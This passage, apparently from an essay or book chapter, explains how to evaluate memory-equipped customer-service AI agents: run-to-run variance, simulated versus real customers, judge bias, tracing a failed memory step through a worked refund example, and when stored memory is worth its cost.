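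Suppose 0.06 of the 0.19 variance in the example comes from differences between tasks and 0.13 from randomness between runs. Five runs of each task reduce the margin from 8.5 points to 5.7, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 4.8. Treating the 500 pairs of runs as 500 separate tasks would wrongly give a margin of 3.8. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging each task's runs before comparing agents.

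*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent can detect a 2-point improvement when an agent's overall score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. However, this only establishes which agent is better on that particular set of tasks, and a shop wants to know which will be better on requests it hasn't seen yet.

Tasks can also be too similar to count separately, as when twenty of them are variations on one water-bottle return. *OpenGameEval* (2026) checked for this because its 84 tasks shared 11 game worlds. Treating each world as the independent unit widened its margins of error by only about 6 percent, but a shop that generates its tests from a few templates may find a larger effect.

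Eight versions can be paired in 28 ways. Even if all eight were equally good, one or two comparisons would probably look significant at the 5 percent level. The designer should choose the main comparison in advance and test the winning version again on new tasks, since the best of eight scores is usually due partly to luck.

### When the customer is a model

Most of these conversations will have a simulated customer, which can also make mistakes. Annotators who reviewed conversations from τ²-bench found simulator errors in 40 percent of the retail conversations, 47 percent of the airline ones and 16 percent of the telecom ones. The errors were serious enough to prevent success in 12, 13 and 6 percent of the conversations, respectively. If such errors occurred independently in 12 percent of runs, a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of 0.60, and its designer might wrongly conclude that it was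 erratic.

Some newer simulators make fewer errors. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), only 4 of 194 conversations contained an error that could prevent success. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, and changing the model that played the user had little effect on the agent's score. These low error rates show that the simulators followed their instructions, but they may still behave unlike real customers.

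On τ-bench's retail tasks, changing the simulator had a larger effect. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent and used four different models to simulate the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent, a gap about as large as the gains a designer might hope for from memory. The designer should therefore test all eight versions with the same simulator and repeat the main comparison with a second one.

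Real people are harder for agents to serve than most simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with them and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of the people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less. Tests with simulators may therefore understate the value of a memory that collects facts from many short messages, though nobody seems to have measured this.

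Simulators can also underestimate how well an agent does with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a 61 percent success rate with people on τ²-bench, compared with 7 to 40 percent for several simulators built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. *Lost in Simulation* found errors in both directions. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 31 percent on tasks it had never solved with a simulator, and 39 percent on tasks it had solved 60 percent of the time with one. Part of the rise from 0 to 31 percent is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, since 39 percent is below the participants' overall average of 45.2.

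An average over people can also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points.

Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. In the study with 451 people, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for humanlikeness than the participants did, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed. The participants also considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check successful. But customers may welcome a refund that the agent isn't allowed to give, so their opinions can't replace the check.

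A biased judge can still be useful for comparing versions if its bias is the same for all of them. Chong's main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave scores 0.43 to 0.96 points higher, out of 5, than two people and two other models did. When each of the other models rescored every answer, the same two features still came out ahead. The bias would distort the comparison if the judge gave long replies higher scores and only the agents with a scratchpad wrote them.

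For the refund agent, code should check the amount, the payment method and whether the customer agreed before the refund was issued. A model can rate tone, with people rating a sample from every version. After using simulation to choose two or three versions, the designer should test them with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Finding the step that failed

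When the chosen agent fails, the designer must find where the right fact or rule was lost. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, define a faulty step as one whose input contains the fact but whose output doesn't. They tested a memory system for text and images, and to trace its 467 failures they replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the answer improved. They traced 394 failures this way. Retrieval caused 34 percent of these, writing 18 percent and updating 10 percent. In the remaining 38 percent, the model had the information it needed and still answered wrongly.

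Other systems fail in different places. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them. Retrieval failures affected 11 to 46 percent of questions, while failures to use a relevant memory affected only 4 to 8 percent. However, the retrieval failures included cases where the fact had never been stored, so a designer who relied on that category might try to improve the search when the fault was in storage.

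The following procedure keeps the steps separate:

| Was the fact or rule... | Log to read | Substitution to try |
|---|---|---|
| Written? | The original message or policy, and the entry the harness made from it | Write the correct entry by hand |
| Kept? | Every later version of the entry, including summaries | Restore the last correct version |
| Retrieved? | The search query, the ranked results and the cut-off | Add the correct entry to the results |
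| Placed in the prompt? | The exact text the model received | Insert the correct item and remove anything that contradicts it |
| Acted on? | The reply, the tool call and the tool's response | Make the correct tool call by hand, in a copy of the database |

After each substitution, the later steps run as usual. Starting at the bottom of the table and working up is easiest, because the tests there take the least effort. If a correct prompt fixes the agent's behaviour, the fault is in the step that assembled the prompt or in an earlier one. The logs then show the earliest step that received the right information and passed on the wrong information.

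The agent's own explanation is a poor guide to the cause of a failure. When Jiang and colleagues planted wrong values in stored records, the agent cited the faulty record in 97 percent of its wrong answers, so its evidence looked sound. Chance can also mislead the designer, since 55 of the 267 answers that became wrong after planted errors were random changes or also occurred after a harmless edit. The designer therefore needs to run the agent several times with each substitution and compare the results with those from a harmless edit, such as reordering the sentences in an entry.

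Suppose Mei Davis asks for the agreed refund on her scratched bottle, and the agent sends $12 instead of $18. The designer first rereads the second conversation to confirm that she and the agent settled on $18, because the expected answer in a test is sometimes wrong. The designer then freezes the prompt from just before the refund and samples the next step twenty times. The agent requests $12 in sixteen samples and asks her for the amount in the other four, so this wasn't a one-off error.

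*Acted on.* In a copy of the database, the designer calls the refund tool with $18, and it works. The tool isn't the problem.

*Placed in the prompt.* The prompt contains $12 and doesn't mention $18. When the designer replaces $12 with $18, the agent requests $18 in all twenty runs. When the designer only reorders the lines, the agent still requests $12 in fifteen of twenty runs. The model is acting on the amount in the prompt, so the fault occurred before the model was called.

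The harness retrieves the five best matches and puts them in the prompt. The $12 entry ranked first and the $18 entry eighth, so the $18 entry was left out. Raising the limit to ten would include it but would not reliably fix the failure. When the designer adds the $18 entry to the results, the prompt contains both amounts, and the agent requests the right one in only eleven of twenty runs.

*Kept.* The store should contain only one agreed amount for this order. Its history shows that nobody changed the $12 entry after the first conversation. The $18 is in a separate entry, so it never replaced the $12.

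In the second conversation, Davis wrote, "Fine, $18 for the scratch and the lid." The model that extracts facts filed the amount under "lid discount" instead of "agreed partial refund". This error, made when the fact was written to the store, is the earliest fault. The designer corrects the field in a copy of the store, so that $18 overwrites $12, and lets the later steps run. The agent requests $18 in all twenty runs.

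To fix the cause, the designer changes the harness to give the extraction model the order's existing entries and an instruction to check whether the new fact replaces one of them. The designer then tests the fix on past conversations in which a customer changed an agreement, and on others in which a customer had two separate agreements about one order, because the new instruction might wrongly merge the two. The shop also owes Davis another $6.

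Automatic tracing can help when there are hundreds of failures. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every memory operation with its inputs and outputs, and had people find the earliest decisive fault in 160 failures. Their best automatic method, using GPT-5.4, chose the same operation as the people did in 46 percent of cases. Using this imperfect tracing to rewrite Mem0's prompts still raised the system's score from 59.1 to 66.7 percent, while rewriting them without it lowered the score to 44.7. A person should still confirm each diagnosis with a substitution before changing a live agent.

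### When more memory is worth its cost

Some parts will pass every test and still not be worth keeping. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure the value of a memory by the losses it prevents in later tasks. If $R(\pi, M)$ is the expected loss when agent $\pi$ has memory $M$, the realised value is

$$V_\pi(M) = R(\pi, \varnothing) - R(\pi, M)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no memory. This can be negative. It can also be zero when the memory contains exactly the right fact, if the agent doesn't use it. In their simplest example, adding the answer to memory does nothing for an agent that can't read it, and an agent that can read it gains nothing from an empty memory. Together, the two changes eliminate all the errors. There is then no single correct way to divide the credit between the memory and the model.

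They also calculate when it is worth keeping old records that the agent may never read. Let $G$ be the loss that reading a record would prevent in a particular conversation, $c$ the cost of reading it and $c_0$ the cost of keeping it available. The net value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G - c,\, 0)\big] - c_0$$

Suppose it costs the shop 2 cents per customer to keep old conversations and 1 cent to search them. In one conversation out of twenty, a search would save $2 on average, and in the others it would save nothing. An agent that searches only when it should is worth 0.05 × $1.99 − $0.02, or about 8 cents per customer. One that always searches is worth 7 cents, and one that never searches loses 2 cents. The 8-cent figure holds only if the agent recognises when a search is worthwhile. Saha's coding agent never searched its notes, despite instructions to do so, so a simple rule that triggers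 a search before every refund may be the better choice.

Lin and colleagues tested memory on 3,075 questions about long conversations, using a short summary written before the question was known, a keyword search of the original text, or both. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek Flash scored 0.388 with the summary, 0.410 with the search and 0.598 with both, so the summary and the search supplied different information. On PersonaMem, a test about users' changing preferences, adding the search to the summary raised the same model's score by only 0.015, an increase that could be due to chance.

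The amount of input saved depended on how often the agent reused the summary. On LoCoMo, where each conversation had about 200 questions, the summary and search together used 7 percent as much input as reading the full history every time, and scored slightly higher. On LongMemEval, each history had only one question, so writing the summary used up the entire saving. If most customers contact the shop only once, the shop can store conversations as they are and summarize them only for customers who return.
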